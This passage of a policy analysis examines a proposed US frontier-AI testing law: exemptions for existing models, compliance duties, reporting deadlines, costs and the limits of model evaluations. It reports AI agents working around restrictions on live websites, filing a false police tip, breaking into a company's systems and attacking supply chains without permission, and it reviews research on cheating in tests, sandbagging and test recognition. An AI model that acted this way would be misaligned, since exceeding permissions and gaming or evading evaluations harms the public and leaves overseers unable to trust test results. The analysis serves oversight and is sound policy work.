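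Economists could use power plants to study whether an exemption kept old equipment in service. From 1970 the Clean Air Act imposed strict federal limits on new plants and left most existing ones to milder state rules. A later amendment applied the strict rules to old plants if their owners made major modifications. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that units from 1978 or earlier still generated 45 percent of the electricity from fossil-fuel units in 2010 and emitted 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide.

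That doesn't prove the exemption preserved them, since coal plants last a long time anyway. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) used records from 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983 to separate the exemption's effect from plants' normal longevity. It found that stricter treatment of new plants raised the average age of equipment, but it detected no significant effect on emissions. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) looked at factories in New York State and concluded that the rule discouraged owners from modifying old plants but did little to make them close. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that owners of coal plants spent less on them when they feared enforcement of the modification rule, without a clear change in efficiency or emissions.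 The exemption therefore distorted owners' decisions, but its effect on pollution is less certain than critics of exemptions usually suggest.

### Where the comparison fails

Few developers would keep selling an old flagship model just to avoid a safety test. An exemption keeps an old product in service when the savings from avoiding regulation exceed the benefits of replacing it. That can happen with power plants, which run for 40 years or more, because pollution equipment can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a new plant makes the same electricity as the old one. AI developers replace their products much sooner. OpenAI replaced its best model in 75 days in the autumn of 2026. A test also costs little compared with a training run, and customers will leave a developer if its rivals have something much better.

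An exemption for hosted models would therefore largely expire on its own. Newer models will have overtaken most of today's frontier models before a regulator could write its rules, whereas the 62,000 exempted chemicals would still have been in use decades later. This makes the exemption for models both less harmful and less valuable than the one for chemicals.

However, models can stay in use after newer ones overtake them. GPT-4o was 15 months old when its users objected to losing it, and published weights can circulate indefinitely. An old model with new tools may also be able to do things it couldn't do at launch, whereas a chemical doesn't change. Under an exemption, newcomers would have to pay for tests that established companies had avoided on their current products, an advantage that could matter even if it lasted only a year.

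Existing AI models would be harder to evaluate than drugs were. The academy's panels could use clinical trials to judge whether a drug worked better than a placebo. Testers have no equally settled way to establish that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe, so a review of existing models might leave many more cases pending than the FDA had.

### Between exemption and full retesting

Congress could choose several middle courses, and they work differently for the two kinds of model.

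| Option | Hosted models | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed compliance | The developer tests by a deadline or withdraws the model | The developer can stop distributing the weights; copies remain |
| Testing in order of risk | Evaluators start with the most capable and least protected models | The government can test its own copy |
| Testing after modification | The developer's updates bring the duty into force | The developer can't see most changes that other people make |

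Delayed compliance is the simplest option, and the European Union chose it. The delay has to be short enough that the requirement takes effect while the models are still widely used. Two years is reasonable for a factory, but most models spend less time than that near the frontier. Six months would give developers time to prepare and would still cover models in heavy use. A company that planned to retire a model within that period could skip the test and tell its customers the retirement date.

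Testing models in order of risk would follow the approach of the 2016 reform of the chemicals law. A regulator might rank models by what they can do, how easily someone can get round their safeguards, and how many people or sensitive systems depend on them. A widely used model with strong hacking skills would come first. A model that open competitors had already matched could wait, perhaps for ever. The regulator must be able to order a first test without proving that the model is dangerous, or it will be blocked as the EPA was when it tried to ban asbestos under the earlier version of the chemicals law.

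Testing after modification focuses effort on what has changed, but it can also discourage useful changes. In the power-plant studies, owners put off improvements that would have ended their exemption, and a developer might likewise delay a safety fix if it meant a full new evaluation. The law could allow safety fixes with a brief notice and a few targeted checks. It should also count a new tool or a much larger computing budget as a modification, because either can increase a model's abilities without changing its weights.

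Even then, some gains come from users, without any action by the developer. A light test at fixed intervals, like the reassessments that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, would catch those. For a hosted model near the frontier, a baseline test within about six months, followed by short periodic checks, would address most concerns about old models without requiring anyone to repeat a launch. An older model that showed no unusual ability in its first test could then get the lowest priority for later checks.

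## What would a developer have to do to comply?

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to test each model against its own framework, open its records to a licensed assessor, publish a report by release day, and answer the assessor's criticisms on a fixed timetable. It would not need anyone's permission to release a model. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would require permission, which would make the speed of review matter more than the paperwork. If a developer released models as quickly as Google did in autumn 2026, a single team doing 30-day reviews would fall behind at the second model.

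Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the FRONTIER Act becomes law on March 1, 2027, and that a very large company plans to release a new model, Model C, on September 12, 2029. The bill lists duties but doesn't specify how companies should staff them, so much of this table is inference.

| Step | Staff | Computing power and model versions | Confidential records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding coverage | Training engineers, accountants, lawyers | No extra computing | Training logs; revenue and AI spending for 36 months |
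| Internal evaluation | Test engineers, biology and cyber specialists | Chips for long test runs; a near-final version and one without safeguards | Test questions, transcripts, failed runs |
| Assessor access | Security staff, a liaison team | Secure accounts and chips for the assessors; versions that staff use internally | Unredacted results, incident logs, internal policies |
| Fixing faults | Training and safeguards teams | More fine-tuning, then repeat tests on the new version | Details of each weakness and its fix |
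| Release | Senior managers, lawyers | The final version | Full assessments behind any redactions |
| Monitoring | On-call security staff | Filters on users' requests; every version in service | User logs, incident reports |

### Deciding whether the law covers the model

The engineers keep a running total of training operations, because an upgrade can take a model over the threshold, as it did with Model B.

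A developer would have to check its size on the first day of every month, when the bill's size tests apply afresh, because its duties can grow between releases. The totals include affiliates, but the U.S. House of Representatives text defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company close to a threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

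Money spent on security and evaluation counts towards the spending thresholds. A company that had spent $990 million on AI could therefore become a large developer by spending another $10 million on safety tests. A growing company would soon reach the threshold anyway.

### Running the tests

A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess the danger of exceeding its risk thresholds and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Its own evaluation programme therefore needs some outside help, separate from the IVO.

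Testers need at least two versions of Model C: one that doesn't refuse requests, and one close to the version customers will get, whose safeguards they can attack. If staff already use a stronger version internally, that version needs testing too. A late change to any version can make earlier results out of date.

The computing bill is modest by the standards of the industry. Some of the UK institute's cyber tasks used up to 50 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt of that length costs $500, and ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks cost $500,000. A company can rent more computers to run more automated tests at once, but virologists and volunteers for an uplift trial are harder to find.

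The bill is weak on record-keeping. Germer (2026) argued in an opinion article, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill requires companies to keep IVO reports and their supporting material for at least five years, and audit reports for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. It doesn't expressly require them to log every test as they run it, so an assessor who asks in June about failed runs from February may find no record of them.

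The penalties also have a gap. The clause on fines for breaking the IVO rules omits the record-keeping subsection and instead cites the one before it, which lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and places no duties on developers. This is probably a typo, but as written, a company that destroyed the file behind an IVO report might escape that fine.

### Accidents on live systems

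Tests can themselves do harm. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

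In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so less capable systems also need containment.

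Cutting off internet access prevents this kind of accident but makes some tests harder to build. Engineers must build and maintain convincing copies of websites, fake accounts and simulated victims to see how an agent behaves online. Outside assessors need the same precautions, because an IVO that ran a model without safeguards on a poorly isolated machine could cause the same kind of accident.

The FRONTIER Act's list of what a framework should contain covers the theft of model weights but doesn't mention isolating test environments. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original cosponsors, wanted to add containment language after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also pressed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill.

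Whether a developer would have to report a testing accident depends partly on interpretation. "Loss of control" of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. An agent breaking out of its test environment fits the phrase well, while an agent sending a false tip to the police might not. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke such deception. That exception probably wouldn't cover an agent that deceived its developer during a hacking test.

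The 72-hour deadline starts only when the company learns the facts, so a company would not miss it by failing to notice an incident for two months. However, the company's framework must explain how it identifies incidents, and the company could be fined for ignoring its own procedures.

### Letting the assessors in

The IVO's access to records, staff and systems has few limits. The company may impose confidentiality rules only if it tailors them narrowly to protect trade secrets and business information.

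The annual auditor has less freedom. The company must still provide the records, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid taking notes or copies. An auditor without notes or copies will find it harder to challenge the company's account months later.

Anthropic is one of two companies that already admit outside evaluators voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

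In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners makes these arrangements look stronger than they are. American bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. An IVO would fall between the two. The company would choose and pay it, but Commerce would receive its report at the same time as the company, before the company could redact anything. If officials thought the company had redacted too much from the public version, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

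METR's presence at both companies also suggests that there are few qualified assessors. An organisation that works with two rivals has to keep each one's secrets from the other, and a regulator would have to decide whether such close working relationships met the bill's requirement of independence from the industry.

### The reporting calendar

In the earlier example, the first IVO report could arrive as late as June 1, 2029. The company's calendar for the rest of the year would then look like this.

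| Date in 2029 | What happens | Rule in the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | The IVO sends its report to Commerce and the company | At least every six months |
| June 15 | The company replies to the IVO with its fixes, made or planned | 14 days after receiving the report |
| June 22 | The IVO gives its opinion on the reply | 7 days after receiving the reply |
| July 1 | The company files with Commerce, and publishes a summary and a redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
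| September 12 | The company releases Model C and its transparency report | By the time of release |
| September 20, 10 a.m. | The company learns of a critical safety incident | The 72-hour clock starts |
| September 23, 10 a.m. | The company reports the incident to Commerce | 72 hours |
| October 1 | The IVO decides that Model C's abilities have made its June findings invalid | The IVO has 7 days to report |
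| October 8 | The IVO sends a supplemental report | Latest date |
| October 15 and 22 | The company replies, then the IVO gives its opinion | 7 days each |
| October 29 | The company files its response with Commerce | 21 days after receiving the report |
| December 1 | The IVO sends its next regular report | Six months after June 1 |

A developer must also provide quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

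A company can rewrite a policy in fourteen days but often can't retrain a model and test it again in that time, so the bill lets it describe the action it "intends to take". A company could therefore meet every deadline by promising action, although the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check whether it has kept its promises. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, wants the bill to give the government more ways to push companies to close gaps early.

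A company's promise to adopt the IVO's fix has more force if the company writes the fix into its own framework. It must comply with that framework, so ignoring the fix later would be a violation. The company could change the framework back, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

Fines reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If the company filed its July 1 report with Commerce ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. If it also published the summary ten days late, the maximum would double. The smallest company in the top tier earns about $4.6 million a day on average, so a single continuing violation could cost it roughly a fifth of its daily revenue. Defying an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison.

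### Release day and afterwards

Besides any risk assessments, Model C's transparency report must cover practical matters such as supported languages and intended uses. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain each redaction publicly and send the Under Secretary the full text. A knowingly false statement is a violation unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

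If security requires the company to release Model C first to partners who have agreed to confidentiality, the bill also lets it send the report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until a wider release. A launch like Mythos Preview's might qualify if the partners were bound to confidentiality, but a launch the company had already advertised would be less likely to.

After release, the company has to watch for thefts, losses of control and new abilities in every version it runs. The IVO needs some of the same information, because a supplemental report depends on learning that something has changed. The IVO's timetable does not delay the launch. In the example, customers had been using Model C for 26 days when the supplemental report arrived, and they could keep using it while the company and the IVO exchanged letters.

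### More laws under the November revision

The July bill would have stopped states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. A company would therefore have to track several sets of rules.

If the revised bill keeps the July deadlines, the company could have to file three reports on the September 20 incident. Those to Commerce and New York would be due within 72 hours, and the one to California within 15 days, by October 5. The company could probably reuse most of the text, but its lawyers would have to check the incident against three definitions in the first three days. Its release reports would have to meet the strictest requirement on each point.

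### Four models in seven weeks

The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report for each new model but no prior review. According to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that pace, a company would release about eleven models in the six months between IVO reports.

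Approval before release would be much harder to fit into a developer's release schedule. Suppose a licensing authority took 30 days to review each model, the maximum in the June executive order's voluntary framework, and four models became ready at even intervals over 49 days.

| Model | Ready | Approved, one team | Approved, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Second | Day 16 | Day 60 | Day 46 |
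| Third | Day 33 | Day 90 | Day 63 |
| Fourth | Day 49 | Day 120 | Day 79 |

With one team, the fourth model waits 71 days, and each further model would wait about two weeks longer than the one before. With two teams, every review starts immediately and no model waits more than 30 days. A queue forms only when models arrive faster than the teams can review them. On average, 30 ÷ 16.3, or about 1.8, reviews would be under way at any time. If six companies each released models at this rate, about eleven reviews would run at once, a heavy load for the government's testing centre.

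The authority could shorten its reviews instead. A single team would have to finish each one in 16 days, which might be enough for automated tests but would leave little time for uplift trials or long attacks by experts.

It could also skip incremental versions. If it reviewed only the first and third models, one team could handle both, since they would arrive 33 days apart. But it is hard to know in advance which versions are incremental, because a small change in the version number can come with a large jump in ability, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be better to run a day or two of automated tests on every version, then fully review any that had clearly gained a dangerous ability, than to rely on the version number. Reviewers could also reuse much of their work when several models came from the same training run.

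### What compliance would cost

The FRONTIER Act contains no estimate of its cost to companies. The Congressional Budget Office usually produces one after a committee approves a bill, and this bill is still in committee. A rough calculation can still give the scale of the cost.

Suppose a very large developer employs 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each, including overheads, and spends $5 million on computing and $10 million on assessors and auditors. Its compliance budget would be $40 million a year. The smallest developer in the top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so compliance would add about 1.2 percent to that. A company that had just qualified as large would spend about $333 million a year on AI. If it needed a quarter of the $40 million, compliance would add 3 percent.

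Delaying a release could cost more than all of this. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year, holding it back for 30 days postpones about $820 million in revenue. Much of that isn't lost, because customers would keep paying for the old model. But even if the old model kept nine-tenths of that revenue, the delay would cost about $82 million, twice the year's compliance budget in this example. These figures leave out the benefit of preventing an accident, which could be far larger.

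### Smaller developers

Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance. The July bill distinguishes between developers more than the June draft did. The draft would have required large developers to retain IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill would require this only of very large ones.

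A smaller frontier developer would mainly need staff to write release reports and to notice and report incidents. That burden is light, and it is too light for some companies because the size tests require both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product to sell would not count as large. It could build a very powerful model and use it internally without publishing a framework, hiring an auditor or sending quarterly summaries. Congress could close this gap by letting high spending alone put a company in a higher tier.

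### Open-weight developers

A company that publishes a model's weights has to do more of its safety work before release, while it still controls every copy. Its testers should remove the safeguards, train the model further, and give it better tools, as a capable attacker would.

A developer that publishes its model's weights has lighter duties afterward. The framework's cybersecurity requirement covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it doesn't apply to the published ones. The company also cannot monitor what people do with the model on their own computers, so it may never learn the facts that would trigger the 72-hour deadline.

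Open-weight developers may still struggle to hire an IVO. An IVO's licence depends on how well safeguarded the models it verifies turn out to be, so a cautious IVO might charge more to verify a model that its developer can't fix after release, or refuse to take on the client.

### Foreign developers

The bill makes no exception for foreign companies. It covers any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its revenue and spending tests are not limited to the United States. A Chinese company that sold American customers access to a frontier model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

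Enforcing them would be harder. An IVO would need to interview staff and read unredacted records in China, where the Data Security Law restricts giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official permission. If the company refused, the Justice Department could sue, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from a business with no American assets. American partners would be easier to reach, since an emergency order could also bind a US cloud company that hosted the model under contract and knew of the order.

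Even that leverage mostly disappears if the foreign company gives its weights away, because American users could download the model from abroad. Its American competitors would still have to pay for auditors, assessors and reports.

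## Are the tests good enough to decide whether a model may be released?

Current tests can justify holding a model back if they find a dangerous ability, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe. A law can still work despite this weakness if it only requires tests and a published report. If release depends on the results, the law must specify what happens when the evidence is limited, because the federal testing centre lacks the money and staff to make it much stronger.

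### What a result establishes

A model that completes a simulated attack on a corporate network has shown that it can do so, at least under those conditions. Evaluators still have to read the record of the run, because the model may have cheated, as UK AISI found models doing in all its cyber evaluations. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. Once evaluators have ruled out cheating, the finding stands even if the model later fails the same test.

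A failed attempt is harder to interpret than a successful one. A model that carries out an attack successfully once in ten attempts on average would still fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). An attacker who could try a hundred times using that model would almost certainly succeed.

Testers may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability. To estimate this gap, they raise the computing budget, try other scaffolds, or fine-tune the model on a few solved examples, and see how much the score rises. If the score levels off, they have probably come close to the limit of those methods, but if it is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound. UK AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing changed how fast frontier models appeared to improve. Starace's 28-point gap between scaffolds suggests how far off a single set-up can be.

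A model might also underperform on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 UK AISI ran a game to compare ten ways of detecting it. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify those. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored their full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That hardly matters for a release decision, because officials need to know what a model can do more than why it did badly at first. The game used models trained to underperform, so it is not evidence that released models sandbag.

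### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. The researchers collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether it was reading a test or real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

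The models were asked directly, and a model that answers correctly when asked may never consider the question unprompted. Style also affected the answers. In a smaller comparison, every model judged Claude Opus 4.5's work to be the most like real use, regardless of who had requested it. Li and colleagues only partly corrected for this, so small differences between models mean little.

Agents can also work out who is testing them. When UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though the institute had taken countermeasures beforehand.

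It is less clear that recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the experiments, which have mixed results. Knecht and colleagues found that when a reasoning model's output states that it is being tested, its behaviour changes little. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that recognition and changed behaviour can occur together. They then adjusted the model's internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which an outside assessor may not have.

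The problem is worse for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent obeys limits, than for tests of ability. A model can fake good behaviour, but finishing a 32-step attack without cheating requires skill.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output too often included statements that it was being tested. That was probably the right decision, but it would leave a regulator with no finding to act on.

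### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark loses its value when models approach the top score, because large gains in ability then raise the score only slightly. NIST (2026) published a chart from CAISI's study of GLM-5.2 in which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 to 1. Gaining 400 points raises its odds to 10 to 1, or 91 percent of tasks solved. Another 400 points raises them to 100 to 1, or 99 percent. On a set of 42 problems, that second gain amounts to only three or four more solved.

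The score on *Bench the Weights* rose from 29 to 73 percent in 75 days, which multiplied the odds of success between six and seven times. If the odds rose by the same factor again, the score would reach about 95 percent, and only about two of the 42 problems would be left to distinguish strong models. If a regulator proposed a rule with a threshold based on such a benchmark, the threshold might be useless before the public comment period closed.

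Test questions can also leak into training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory. *MathArena* (2025) avoids this by testing models on competition problems as soon as the organisers publish them. It found strong signs that problems from a well-known 2024 competition were already in models' training data.

The usual defence is to keep questions private. NIST did this in July for a new platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and the government needs a supply of new ones. Companies are providing some help. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of risk in chemistry and the first released through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

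In its budget for the centre, IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. That looks too optimistic for any test on which scores can more than double in 75 days.

### The tested version and the released one

Test results apply only to the version of a model that testers had. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version people could download, it ranked 32nd. This ranking was not a safety test, but a developer could also pass a safety test with a different version from the one it releases, by accident or on purpose.

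It is hard to tell whether two versions of a model differ in ability. UK AISI tested one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview in April and a newer one in May on the same simulated attack. The April checkpoint finished it in three of ten attempts, and the May checkpoint in six of ten. If the two were equally able, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18 percent of the time. Ten attempts each are too few to show whether the newer checkpoint is more capable, and each attempt takes a lot of computing.

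For a hosted model, a law could require the developer to record exactly which weights the evaluators tested and to report any change. The record would also have to cover filters and tools. This is harder for open models, because users make the final version and can remove the safeguards that evaluators tested. In October UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

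### Twenty releases, one of them dangerous

When dangerous models are rare, even a fairly accurate test can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, one of them is dangerous, and a test is right 90 percent of the time for both dangerous and safe models. On average, it would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so a blocked model is about twice as likely to be safe as dangerous.

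Now suppose the government also tests 40 older models. The result depends on how many of those are dangerous, which nobody knows beforehand.

| Models tested | Dangerous | Caught | Missed | Safe models held | Chance that a held model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 20 new and 40 older, with 2 of the older ones dangerous | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 32% |
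| 20 new and 40 older, with none of the older ones dangerous | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 13% |

If the older models are as risky as the new ones, testing them finds 1.8 dangerous models already in use and raises 3.8 false alarms. If they are all safe, testing them raises four false alarms. A false alarm about an older model also does more harm, because customers depend on the model. A failed test on an older model should therefore lead first to a second test or a narrow restriction, unless the danger is imminent.

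The 90 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. Evaluators can't measure accuracy the way doctors do for a diagnostic test, by trying it on patients whose condition they have established by other means, because there is no collection of models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe. The nearest substitute is an exercise like the sandbagging game, in which the organisers know the right answers because they built the models.

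### What the testing centre can handle

CAISI has about $15 million for the year. Congress provided $10 million (the figure ABC News gives), and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimated that the centre needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that budget request before Mythos Preview came out.

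The centre doesn't publish a headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's British counterpart has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing. The centre seems unlikely to grow soon, since NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, lists six small teams and states that none is hiring.

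The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

The centre's published work in 2026 is narrower than its private work. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments, and Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to allow the research to be published. Yet NIST lists later assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, along with an earlier one of a fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and draft guidance on uplift studies. The restriction therefore seems to apply mainly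 to American models, which a federal testing law would chiefly affect. Outsiders cannot judge how well the centre tests those models.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of how quickly it can evaluate a model. Z.ai released the model on June 16, and CAISI dated its 21-page assessment July 8, 22 days later. A closed model might take longer, because the evaluators would also have to settle contracts, security and access with its developer.

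### OpenAI's blueprint and the missed deadline

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which it announced in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Under the proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. The developer would have to disclose the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

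Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the proposal clause by clause in a comment with the same main title. She concluded that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" and is weakest when the centre is busiest. Publishing the findings and the threat of lawsuits both put some pressure on a developer, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

In the error-rate example, if each evaluation took 22 days, one team working without a break could finish about 16 a year, so four of the 20 models would be released untested. The expected number of dangerous models caught would fall from 0.9 to 0.72, assuming developers always follow the recommendation. A developer with a doubtful model would also have a reason to submit it when the queue was long.

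OpenAI's text partly addresses this by starting the duty only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That protects the scheme's first year better than later ones, because the number of releases could grow beyond what the staff can handle. OpenAI also wanted to keep officials from holding up gradual releases. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but thinks removing the only hard stop does reduce safety.

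She suggests funding the centre to match its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but with four more models arriving each year than the team could test, it would only postpone the choice. Congress could instead make the default depend on whether the release can be reversed. A hosted model could go to a limited group of customers when the deadline passed, while a developer that planned to publish its model's weights would have to wait.

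### Can other evidence fill the gaps?

More tests would help if their mistakes were independent. If the regulator ran three such tests on each of the 20 models and followed the majority result, it would on average catch 0.97 dangerous models a year and wrongly hold about 0.5 safe ones, both better than with a single test. But tests that share a weakness will usually make the same mistake. A model that recognises one of them may well recognise all three, so testing by a second team with different methods helps more than a repeat by the first team.

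Monitoring after release catches some of what the tests miss. On September 28, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework would make such checks routine through "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Monitoring is a poor substitute for a test before release when the weights are public or when the first misuse could kill many people.

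Private assessors could add testing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. That overstates the problem, since two governments also test models, but letting a company choose its assessor does weaken the evidence. Khan questions whether the country needs a private industry of assessors. Governments usually certify outside assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, and she counts only about five frontier developers. She allows that new versions and internal use could create enough work to justify using both government and private assessors. A Democratic aide described a sensible division of the work to Roll Call, in which national security agencies would test whether models help with biological or nuclear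 weapons and outside groups would test whether agents deceive their operators or escape.

Developers can bring the evidence together in a safety case, which UK AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The institute has published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. A developer making that argument would need to show that the tests cover what an attacker needs, that the testers drew out nearly all of the model's ability, that the model did not deliberately underperform, and that customers will get the version tested. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent. An official who assessed each claim separately could easily approve an argument with about a one in five chance of being wrong.

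Developers can no longer make that kind of argument for the strongest models, because those models have completed full simulated attacks. They have to argue instead that safeguards will keep malicious people from using the ability, and UK AISI published an example of such a case in 2025. The developer writes the argument and has an incentive to make it persuasive, so a regulator needs experts who can find and test its weak claims. Those same experts are needed to run the evaluations, and there are already too few of them for that.
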